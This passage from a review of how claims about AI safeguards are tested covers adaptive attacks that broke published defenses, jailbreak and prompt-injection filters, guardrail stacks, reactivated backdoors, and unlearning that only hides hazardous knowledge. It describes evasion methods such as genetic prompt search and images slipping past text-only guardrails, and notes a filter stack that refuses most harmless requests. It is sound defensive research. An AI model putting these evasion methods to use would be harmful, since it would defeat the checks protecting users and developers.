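| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | 8 | 8 | Eight types of defense for agents | White-box | Attacks succeeded more than half the time |
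| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | 12 | A wide range of techniques | Mostly black-box, with the filters' scores | Attacks succeeded, in most cases over 90% of the time |

The total of 52 counts some techniques twice. Both 2025 studies attacked prompt sandwiching, for example. Croce and Hein re-scored many models with one fixed test, so their results are a better guide to how far off a typical claim is. Only 20 of the 58 models scored more than ten percentage points below their reported accuracy. But a fixed test misses some attacks, so the true gaps were probably larger.

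A reader should therefore presume a new defense's reported score is too high, at least until someone other than its developers has attacked it. The defense may still have some effect, though. ME-Net and the dropout detector both kept some of their effect under strong attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they broke may improve robustness.

### Selection and unpublished failures

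The 2018 study comes closest to a fair sample, because Athalye's team took every defense paper at one conference except those with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. The result doesn't cover those kinds of defense. Seven of nine is 78%, but with so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for similar defenses runs from about 45% to 94%.

Tramèr's team chose defenses that each illustrated a different idea. If a conference had accepted ten refinements of adversarial training and one new kind of detector, the team would have picked one of each. Novel mechanisms, which have the worst record, therefore make up a larger share of the sample than of the field. But every defense in the sample had passed peer review at a leading conference, and defenses that haven't may be weaker still.

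Publication habits may also distort the record. A researcher who spends a month failing to break a defense has little to publish, because the failure may only mean that the attack was weak. Tramèr and colleagues observe that papers on broken defenses typically show only the final, successful attack, which leaves out the failed attempts that came before it. Researchers are probably no more forthcoming about defenses they never broke, but nobody knows how many of those there are. The 2018 and 2020 studies are less exposed to this problem because both teams reported on every defense they selected, including the two that Athalye's team could not break.

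The attackers were also unusually skilled. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote four of the five studies that set out to break defenses, and most of his co-authors were specialists too. Their success shows that a weakness exists and that an expert can find it. The studies did not test how soon an ordinary criminal would find it.

### Privacy, unlearning and backdoors

If the failures came from some peculiarity of image classifiers or chatbots, other kinds of machine-learning defense should have fared better. Mostly they haven't.

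A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, found that researchers were still testing defenses against these attacks with weak or non-adaptive methods. Researchers also averaged the attacker's success over a whole dataset. Suppose an attacker can identify 1% of the records with certainty and guesses at random on the rest. The attacker is right 50.5% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the defense fails completely for the people in that 1%.

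Evaluations can also overstate the risk. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) concludes that membership inference attacks pose only a weak threat under realistic conditions. Developers who rely on these attacks to measure privacy may choose stronger defenses than they need and make their models less useful.

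Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model. The best-known can reduce a model's score on questions about hazardous subjects to the level of guessing. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) found that the methods mostly hid the knowledge instead of erasing it. The methods withstood some attacks, such as reading the knowledge from the model's internal activations, but failed against attacks much like those that defeat refusal training. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of one model's hazardous abilities.

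A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger, such as a small mark on an image. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) lists several detection methods that attackers defeated by designing their backdoors to evade them. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) found that supposedly removed backdoors remained dormant and could be reactivated.

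A later review, *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and ran more than 3,000 experiments on 16 defenses. Their effectiveness varied substantially with the dataset, the model and the rest of the set-up. The review used five common attacks rather than attacks tailored to each defense, so it is stronger evidence that testing is inconsistent than that the defenses fail against an informed attacker.

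### Why image results and language results differ

A simple program usually beats a person at attacking image models. Nasr and colleagues point out that this is unusual, since in most computer security people find the important attacks and programs take over only for simple searches such as password cracking. Image researchers were used to PGD, a reliable attack that takes little compute, and expected something similar to work on language models. But automated attacks on text turned out to be slow, compute-intensive and often worse than a skilled person. This was the case in October 2025, before OpenAI's GPT-Red outdid the human participants in one contest's scenarios.

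This difference affects how much a reader can learn from a failed attack. If a well-run PGD attack fails on an image classifier with sound gradients, there is a fair chance that no other attack would do much better. A failed search against a language model is weaker evidence, because the search covers only a tiny part of what someone could write.

The two fields also define success differently. An image attack succeeds if it changes the label without changing any pixel by more than a set amount, and a program can check both conditions. Harm has no boundary that a program can check in this way, so a jailbreak test needs a list of forbidden requests and a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful, and two teams can reasonably choose different ones. Two image papers that report 50% robust accuracy at the same bound are therefore roughly comparable, while two jailbreak papers that report a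 50% success rate may not be. The language results are more realistic, however, because anyone can send an email to an agent's user, while few criminals can edit the pixels inside a company's data stream.

### From single defenses to layered systems

Most of the studies attacked one defense at a time, whereas companies usually combine several. The case for combining them depends on whether they miss different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the chance that an attack gets past two filters as

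$$\rho\, s_1 s_2 + p_1 p_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of attacks that each filter misses, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the matching standard deviations, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. If each filter misses 20% and the misses are unrelated, only 4% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 12%. With a correlation of 1, the second filter adds nothing and 20% get through.

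The formula applies only when both filters face the same inputs. A real attacker looks for inputs that get past the whole system, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a complete stack of safeguards. They placed seven around Vicuna-7B, including a guard model (a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers). For each of 100 harmful requests, a genetic search combined sentences from a fixed list until it found a framing that worked.

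| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Strongest single safeguard other than the guard model | 65% |
| All six safeguards other than the guard model | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven | 2% |

The guard model provided nearly all of the protection. The six other safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, compared with the 47% estimated from their separate results. In every comparison precise enough to detect a difference, the assembled system was weaker than such estimates predicted. One reason is that some safeguards change the text or the model's output, which affects what the others receive.

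In a second attack, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. It got past the guard model 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many tries as the genetic search. The guard had recognised the genetic search's text as a jailbreak, but the rewriting attack made the request itself look harmless. The 2% for the full stack comes from the genetic search, so it probably understates what a more varied attacker could achieve.

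The stack also refused far too many harmless requests. It refused 83% of those that resembled harmful ones, compared with 8% for the model alone, and 398 of 400 in a second set. Few companies could sell such a system, and loosening the filters would presumably let more attacks through.

This is one stack, tested on small models that were several years old and only against single-message jailbreaks. It still shows that results for separate defenses can mislead in both directions. The stack resisted the genetic search far better than six of its seven parts did alone, but adding those six to the guard model barely improved resistance. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

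Neither the studies in the first table nor Alotaibi and Ahmed's tested monitoring or account bans. Both could make jailbreaking a hosted model much harder, because the operator sees every failed attempt and can close the account. The search by Nasr's team often needed a few dozen queries to succeed, so an operator who banned users after five suspicious messages would interrupt many such searches. An attacker could open more accounts, at some cost. Bans do much less against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim and the attacker can practise on a private copy of a similar system. Bans also can't stop an attacker who has downloaded the model's weights.

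### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Many people argue that safeguards are worth having even if attackers can break them. The 2020 review of backdoors acknowledges that defenses can make attacks require more resources even if they can't prevent them. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument for filters, which are easy to install and stop some careless or opportunistic attackers. Measurements also support it, since attacks took about 2.6 times as long against Meta-SecAlign and about 13 times as long against the jailbreak detector RTV.

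The usual reply is that this extra work for the attacker is too small to count as security. A few more queries, or even a day on a cluster of graphics processors, won't stop anyone with a serious motive. An attacker may also have to search only once. If a text takes 800 tries to find and then works on 1,000 victims, the search took less than one try per victim. But the successful attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed rarely worked on a different model, so an attacker would have to keep searching as developers replaced their models.

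Both sides have a point, and which one is right in a given case depends on numbers that most papers don't report. Anyone who claims that a defense makes attacks harder should say how much harder, and for which attacker. Defenses can also make an agent less useful. Two of the filters that Nasr's team tested nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks an agent completed, which is a large loss for users in exchange for stopping only careless attackers.

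### The defense trilemma

A run of broken defenses can't prove that the next one will fail. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, tried to prove something close to that for one class of defense. They consider a wrapper $D$, which rewrites each prompt $x$ before the model sees it. A score $f(x)$ measures how far the model's behavior on $x$ departs from what its developer wants, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold $\tau$. The theorem says that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

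- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so $D(x) = x$ whenever $f(x) < \tau$.
- Completeness: every rewritten prompt is safe, so $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for all $x$.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each prompt is a number from 0 to 1, its score is that number, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999 alone. If it is continuous, it can't jump at 0.5, so it must leave 0.5 alone too. That prompt's score is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete. The same argument proves the general result for any space of prompts that is connected (has no gaps) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

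Missing one point on the boundary may not matter. If the model's behavior at the threshold is a polite refusal, the theorem is true and harmless, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger theorem therefore looks at prompts near such a boundary point $z$. It says that the wrapper leaves a prompt unsafe whenever

$$f(x) > \tau + \ell(K+1)\,\mathrm{dist}(x, z)$$

Here $K$ limits how much the wrapper can stretch the distance between prompts, and $\ell$ is the fastest rate at which the score changes in the directions the wrapper moves prompts. If both are 1, the wrapper can lower the score by at most 2 for each unit of distance from $z$. Suppose the score rises by 5 per unit in some direction. A prompt 0.1 units from $z$ in that direction is then 0.5 above the threshold. The wrapper can lower its score by at most 0.2, so the prompt stays unsafe.

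Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it doesn't show whether real defenses satisfy them, and many don't. The theorem assumes continuity, and a filter that blocks a prompt when its score passes a threshold isn't continuous. In the simple case, a wrapper that leaves everything below 0.5 alone and turns everything else into 0 is both useful and complete. Bhatt and colleagues give this counterexample, and they exclude hard filters, output checks, safety training, changes to the model's design and human review from the theorem. However, their introduction lists input classifiers among the defenses that share the wrapper's structure, which could lead a hasty reader to apply the result too widely.

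Text is also not continuous. Bhatt and colleagues answer that anyone can draw a continuous surface through a finite set of scored prompts, and that the theorem then applies to the surface. But the boundary point it finds may lie between real prompts, where it matches nothing an attacker could type. They also prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a defect, since a filter can be designed to replace every attack with the same harmless text. But it means that any monitoring has to check the prompt before the wrapper rewrites it.

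The experiments add little support for a pessimistic reading. Bhatt and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid of prompts that varied in how indirectly they asked for something unsafe and how much authority they claimed. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. In the main check, the defense left every prompt unchanged, so all 66 stayed unsafe, as the theorem predicted. They then tried a smooth wrapper that moved the prompts, but in directions that barely lowered the score. The theorem correctly predicted three of the 68 cells that were unsafe afterwards. When they dropped the continuity requirement and let the wrapper move each unsafe prompt by up to eight grid steps, no cell stayed unsafe. A complete defense was therefore possible on this grid, though a grid of 82 cells is far simpler than language.

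## What evidence a state-of-the-art claim needs

Developers may call a safeguard state of the art after it beats its rivals on a benchmark. The phrase literally means only that nobody has anything better, but readers may also take it to mean that attackers can't get past the safeguard, or that a company can rely on it. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

### Best available, robust or adequate

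A state-of-the-art claim compares a defense with its rivals, so it can be true even when all of them are poor. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, tested their own jailbreak filter and four rivals with adaptive attacks. Their filter did best, but it caught only 48% of the attack prompts. The runner-up caught 22%.

A robustness claim holds if attackers with the access and number of tries stated in the safeguard's threat model succeed no more often than the developer said they would. The claim for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 held even though the model misclassified about half of the images under attack, because its developers had not claimed higher accuracy.

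Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on what happens when it fails. If a filter stops 99% of prompt injections and an attacker emails a million agents, about 10,000 of the emails get through. That hardly matters if the worst result is a flan recipe in a recruiter's message, but it matters a great deal if the agents can make payments. A weak safeguard can therefore be adequate for a harmless system, and even a robust one can be inadequate if real attackers have more freedom than its threat model allows. Adequacy also depends on monitoring, account bans and limits on an agent's tools, so evaluators have to judge the whole system rather than rely on results for separate layers.

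### Nine requirements

The requirements below apply mainly to claims of robustness. Each responds to a way in which an earlier test went wrong.

1. The developer states who the attacker is, what counts as a success and what result would refute the claim. Kuo and colleagues got past TAR without any fine-tuning, but TAR's developers had considered only fine-tuning, so the attack did not refute them.
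2. The developer fixes every setting before the test and gives the attackers the exact system. In 2018, Carlini attacked a faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning, and the mistake took two years to come out.
3. People with no stake in the result then design the attacks. Most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented had already passed their own developers' adaptive tests.
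4. The testers report success at several budgets. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries, but in only 66% after 320.
5. The testers show that the attack works and obeys the threat model. They can run it on an undefended system and on a copy with a planted weakness, and measure each finished input. AgentDojo's fixed template never succeeded even against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, and the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere broke the perturbation bound.
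6. People check the automatic judge's verdicts by hand. One attack on StruQ learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times.
7. The developer reports false alarms and lost usefulness. The stack of seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested stopped nearly all attacks in their genetic search, but it also refused most of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.
8. Rivals face equally strong attacks. Thermometer encoding seemed to beat adversarial training only because its developers' attack worked badly on it.
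9. The developer sets a date for re-testing, and brings it forward if the model or the available attackers change. Argon resisted every attack by three older Gemini models at 150 tries, but not every attack by Argon itself.

### What a number of tries can show

Suppose testers make 15,000 independent attempts of the same kind and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, the chance of so clean a result is $(1-p)^{15000}$. That chance falls to 5% when

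$$(1-p)^{15000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{15000} = 0.0002$$

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that such attempts succeed no more than about 0.02% of the time. A 0.02% success rate may still be too high, because an attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also requires the attempts to be independent, which they rarely are in an adaptive test. Deep and colleagues reported zero leaks in 15,000 attacks on a check that blocked replies containing known secrets. Their attacker built each round of messages on the best earlier ones, so the 15,000 attacks are better described as three long searches of 5,000 each. Three searches without a success are consistent with a fairly high failure rate:

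$$1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

The success rate of such searches could be as high as 63%, since at that rate all three would still fail 5% of the time. Neither bound applies to an attacker who searches differently, because a new method could work every time even if the old one failed 15,000 times.

A low success rate per try can be misleading too. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 150 tries works is

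$$1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 0.78$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 320 attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could therefore truthfully report a 1% attack success rate for a system that a patient attacker would nearly always break.

Real attacks don't follow this formula exactly, because some scenarios are harder to break than others and attackers can learn from earlier tries. In the extreme case, attacks always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the rest. The average success rate is then 1% per try, but 150 tries still break only 1% of the scenarios. If attackers never learn, differences in difficulty can only bring the total below 78%. Learning can raise it, as Jain and colleagues found when they gave attackers a memory of earlier tries.

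Testers therefore have to measure success at each budget instead of calculating it from the rate for one try. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues asked image researchers for a similar curve of attack success against perturbation size, extended until the attack always works. They also asked testers to check that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't raise the success rate. Argon would fail an equivalent check on the number of queries, because its resistance was still falling when the attackers ran out of tries.

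### LADE, a filter whose developers attacked it

LADE, a filter by Lee and colleagues from October 2026, shows how much developers can learn from attacking their own defenses. Before a language model writes an answer, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming first. Lee and colleagues selected the 500 tokens whose average probabilities differed most between harmful and harmless requests. Most of the 500 are not words of refusal such as "Sorry".

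When a new request $q$ arrives, LADE reads these 500 probabilities and scales them to add up to 1, which gives a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}(q)$. It then finds the five most similar lists in a stored set from known harmful requests and computes the average distance to them:

$$d(q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \|\mathbf{x}(q) - \mathbf{x}_j\|_2$$

LADE blocks the request if $d(q)$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$. An attacker therefore has to move the probabilities away from the harmful examples and still get a harmful answer from the same model.

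Lee and colleagues extended GCG, the token-swapping attack, to optimize for both aims, using full knowledge of LADE. Against each rival filter, the attack lowered that filter's harmfulness score instead. They tested all five filters with 50 prompts and the same search budget, using Llama-3-8B as the target. The table shows the share of attack prompts that each filter caught.

| Filter | Ordinary GCG | Adaptive attack |
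|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama-Guard-4 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

Under the ordinary GCG attack, WildGuard, Llama-Guard-3 and LADE looked almost equally good. The adaptive attack revealed differences between them, which is why it matters to attack rival defenses with equal effort. With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence intervals are about 35% to 61% for LADE and 13% to 35% for WildGuard, which is fair evidence that LADE was harder to evade on this model.

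The 48% is less reliable as a measure of LADE's robustness. The attack ran for 200 steps with 128 candidates each, or 25,600 candidates, a tenth of GCG's usual budget. A longer search would probably have evaded LADE more often. However, the table shows only whether a filter caught the prompt, so some of the prompts that LADE missed may not have produced a harmful answer.

Lee and colleagues then tried to repair LADE by adding prompts that had got past it from another attack, AutoDAN, to its stored examples. LADE's detection of other AutoDAN prompts rose from 42% to 93.5%, while false alarms on harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 5.4%. When they reran the adaptive attack against the repaired filter, the filter's accuracy fell from 96% to 48%. The original filter scored 24% in the same comparison, so the repair helped, but much less than the AutoDAN test had suggested.

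The LADE paper says that its defense is "not fully robust to adaptive attacks" and that testing against one adaptive attack can't establish robustness to all of them. This is more candid than most papers whose defenses other researchers later broke. But the 48% result is in an appendix, and the abstract omits it while claiming that LADE "remains robust against a wide range of jailbreak attacks". AutoDAN, one of the ordinary attacks, also got compliant answers from one model, Gemma-7B, on 41 of 50 prompts.

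The paper also shows why a defense should stay fixed during testing. Its main experiments used one configuration for every model. In a further test, where the request asked the model to begin its answer by agreeing, Lee and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and reported near-perfect accuracy. They also chose the blocking threshold after comparing benchmark results for several values. The best value gave 96.6% accuracy, while its nearest neighbors gave 94.0% and 94.1%. A defender can't tune a filter to attacks that haven't arrived yet, so scores from tuned defenses are likely to be somewhat too high.

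LADE's false alarm rate depends heavily on the model and the subject. On Llama-3-8B, LADE blocked 1% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and 3.9% of health questions. On Mistral-7B, it blocked 28% of the first set and 12.8% of the health questions. A hospital that wanted to use the filter with Mistral couldn't learn these rates from a single average.

Lee and colleagues checked their automatic judge against three others on 467 answers. The other judges agreed with it on 85% to 91% of the answers, and LADE's measured failure rate on ordinary harmful requests stayed between 2.0% and 2.8% whichever judge they used. The choice of judge is therefore less likely to have caused a large error. But all four judges are language models and may share mistakes that a person would notice.

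### Which part of the system stopped the attack

A company may place a guardrail, a separate program that screens requests, in front of a model that is also trained to refuse harmful ones. When the system refuses a harmful request, either part may be responsible. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) shows that researchers can easily credit the guardrail with refusals that came from the model.

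They separated the two by using the fixed refusal text that a guardrail returns when it blocks a request. The model never sees a blocked request, so no request can count twice. If the guardrail blocks $G$ requests and the model refuses $M$ of those that reach it, the guardrail's share of the refusals is

$$\frac{G}{G+M}$$

Zhang and colleagues applied this to WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, placed in front of two open-weight models that accept text and images. They sent 100 harmful requests in each setting.

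| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in a picture | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

With 28 blocks and 34 model refusals, for example, the share is 28/62, or 45%. Zhang and colleagues designed this analysis after collecting the data, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. They then registered their predictions, which held when tested on 20 new combinations.

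The setting with the picture can occur in real use. WildGuard can't read images, so it passed every picture, harmful or harmless, but this might not be visible in an ordinary results table. When the model was InternVL3-8B, the system refused 91 of 100 picture requests with a text-only guardrail and all 100 with a guardrail that can read images. The text-only guardrail blocked none of the 91, so the model itself had refused them, while the image-reading guardrail blocked 99. Pixtral-12B often answers such requests. Attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail, 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the one that reads images. If a company had chosen a text-only guardrail because of the refusals with InternVL3-8B and then switched to Pixtral, the guardrail would have given it no protection against these pictures.

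In the 99% setting, the test software gives the guardrail the plain request from the benchmark. This can't happen in real use, where the guardrail sees only the disguised version the attacker sent. The same mistake inflated results for ECSO, a defense that re-checks answers with the help of image captions. In its best result, ECSO seemed to cut attack success by 63 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues gave it only what the attacker had sent, the reduction was 3 points, which could have been chance.

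They traced the error to software that keeps only one copy of each prompt, so it can't distinguish the benchmark's version from the attacker's. They found the same flaw in four other released test programs. A careful researcher who reused the code exactly would have repeated the mistake without knowing it.

The guardrail's share includes blocked requests that the model would have refused anyway, because the guardrail acts before the model. A share of 99% therefore doesn't mean that the guardrail prevented 99% of the harm. To learn what a guardrail adds, testers have to run the same attacks on the same model without it, as in the Pixtral comparison.

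### The 2019 checklist and official guidance

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist already covered many of these requirements. It sorts common mistakes into those that can invalidate a whole evaluation, those that can hide a weakness in many kinds of defense, and those that matter only in special cases. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to state a threat model, release the trained model, report accuracy without an attack, and describe every attack setting. If a defense can reject inputs, they also ask for a curve showing how much ordinary accuracy it loses at each rejection threshold.

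The checklist's developers call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expected some useless defenses to satisfy every item, and noted that adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses then known, did not satisfy them all. They also expected the common mistakes to change, and warned that following the list without thinking about the particular defense would probably do harm.

Carlini and Wagner had seen other researchers misread a test before. Their 2017 study included a zero-knowledge attacker only to expose the weakest detectors. By 2019 they regretted not saying so explicitly, and they asked researchers not to cite the study to justify testing against such a weak attacker. Several papers similarly misread the five warning signs from 2018, treating their absence as proof of robustness.

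The nine requirements can be misused in the same way. A developer could hire an outside team, give it two days and a small budget, and truthfully report an independent adaptive attack. A reader has to ask whether the attackers understood the defense and had a real chance of breaking it. Nasr and colleagues write that evaluators should try as hard as possible to break the defense "and ultimately fail".

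Official guidance is more useful for judging whether a safeguard is adequate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests both models and safeguards. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers misuse safeguards, which it defines as technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. That definition includes jailbreaks but not prompt injections, where the user is the victim. The underlying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, turns five principles into a step-by-step evaluation plan. The paper was published before February 2025, and so before much of the evidence from adaptive attacks on language models.

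AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case for misuse safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It suits the question of whether a safeguard is adequate because the developer has to connect a test result to a risk. If a filter withstands 95% of attacks, the developer has to explain why the remaining 5% are tolerable, for example because monitoring would catch the attacker first, and readers can dispute that explanation directly.

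A developer can use the headings for describing attackers in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy to write a testable claim, but not to decide how much resistance is enough. Official practice is still developing. In October 2026, AISI published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need and said it would work with industry to develop them.

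### Which standard to require

One position is that nobody should claim a defense is robust until outsiders have attacked it. The record supports this well, since independent teams at least partly broke 50 of the 52 defenses they set out to break. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that researchers should presume a defense is not robust until its developers give convincing evidence that it is.

Skilled attackers are scarce, so many defenses would wait years for an independent evaluation, and some would never attract anyone's interest. An independent evaluation can also be wrong, as the faulty attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere showed. Nasr and colleagues point out that a defense's developers are often in the best position to find its weaknesses, and advise them to spend time trying to break it by hand.

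If only formal guarantees counted, as some argue, developers of jailbreak filters could claim nothing, and users would have no way to tell better filters from worse ones. A proof covers even attacks nobody has invented yet, but only for properties that someone can define precisely. Programmers can define "the agent sends no email to an address from an untrusted source", but nobody can completely define a harmful answer. For images, Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the best tested defenses often had far higher estimated robustness than anyone could prove.

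A third approach is to grade claims by the evidence behind them. A scheme could have four levels:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | Stops these known attacks at this rate | Meta-SecAlign's 1.9% on AgentDojo |
| The developers' own adaptive attack | Resisted this attack at this rate and budget | LADE and RTV |
| Adaptive attacks by independent teams | Robust so far, within this threat model | Adversarial training |
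| A proof, or a rule that ordinary code enforces | Holds against every attack that the assumptions cover | Randomized smoothing |

Grades let developers publish honest partial results. If the only choices were "robust" and "broken", Lee and colleagues would have had little reason to report that their filter missed half of the adaptive attacks. The main weakness is that readers drop the qualifications, and developers sometimes leave them out themselves, as in the LADE abstract. A higher grade also doesn't always mean a more useful defense, since a proof about a tiny perturbation may protect users less than a well-tested filter.

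Grading is the best general approach, as long as the grade appears wherever the claim does, including in the abstract and the product description. Developers should save the word "robust" for defenses that have survived strong independent attacks or have a proof. A company has little excuse for relying on a measured success rate where ordinary code can enforce a rule, as it can for an agent's payments or file deletions. None of the four grades shows that a safeguard is adequate, because that also depends on the harm involved and the rest of the system.

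### Cost, misuse and repeatability

Adaptive testing takes time and expertise that a small research group may not have. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that attacked nine defenses in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking the rebuilt versions. But developers can spare attackers most of the rebuilding by releasing the trained model and a script that runs the whole defense with one command.

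Breaking a weak defense can also take few resources, since many successful searches in the 2025 study needed only a few dozen queries. Showing that a defense is strong takes much more, because attackers have to keep trying once the easy methods fail. It is reasonable to ask developers to back stronger claims with more testing. A group with the resources for only a short test can report its result without claiming more.

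Criminals can use published attacks. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their attack algorithm could be misused, but argue that keeping it private would be more dangerous, since companies would go on deploying defenses that only look robust. Their argument is persuasive for attacks on research prototypes, which few people rely on, and for general descriptions of a flaw, but less persuasive for a trained attack model or a working attack text that anyone could use against a popular product the same day.

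A research team can publish its method, budget and results while holding back working attacks until the developer has had time to respond. Tramèr's team and the organisers of the Gray Swan arena both shared attacks privately with the developers concerned. An outside body such as AISI could also keep dangerous attack tools and run them on new systems. This would give developers an independent test without making the tools public, though readers would have to trust the body that ran it.

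Secrecy also makes results hard to repeat. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that Prompt Siren is the only reproducible open-source adaptive attack, and that it rarely succeeded even against an older Gemini model. A developer who used only that tool could make nearly any recent model look secure. Human contests are even harder to repeat, because the participants learn and the companies replace their models.

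Anyone with the same version of the defense can check a successful attack by re-running the input, without repeating the search that found it. But a claim that attackers failed depends on the search itself, so the testers have to record who attacked, with which models, how many tries they made and what they knew. Several runs are also better than one, since Nasr and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same search.

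Fixed suites such as AutoAttack are still useful alongside adaptive attacks because they give every defense the same minimum test, which later teams can repeat exactly. But a repeatable test can still be wrong. The software that Zhang and colleagues examined would have produced the same inflated score every time, and they found the error only when they checked what text the guardrail had received.
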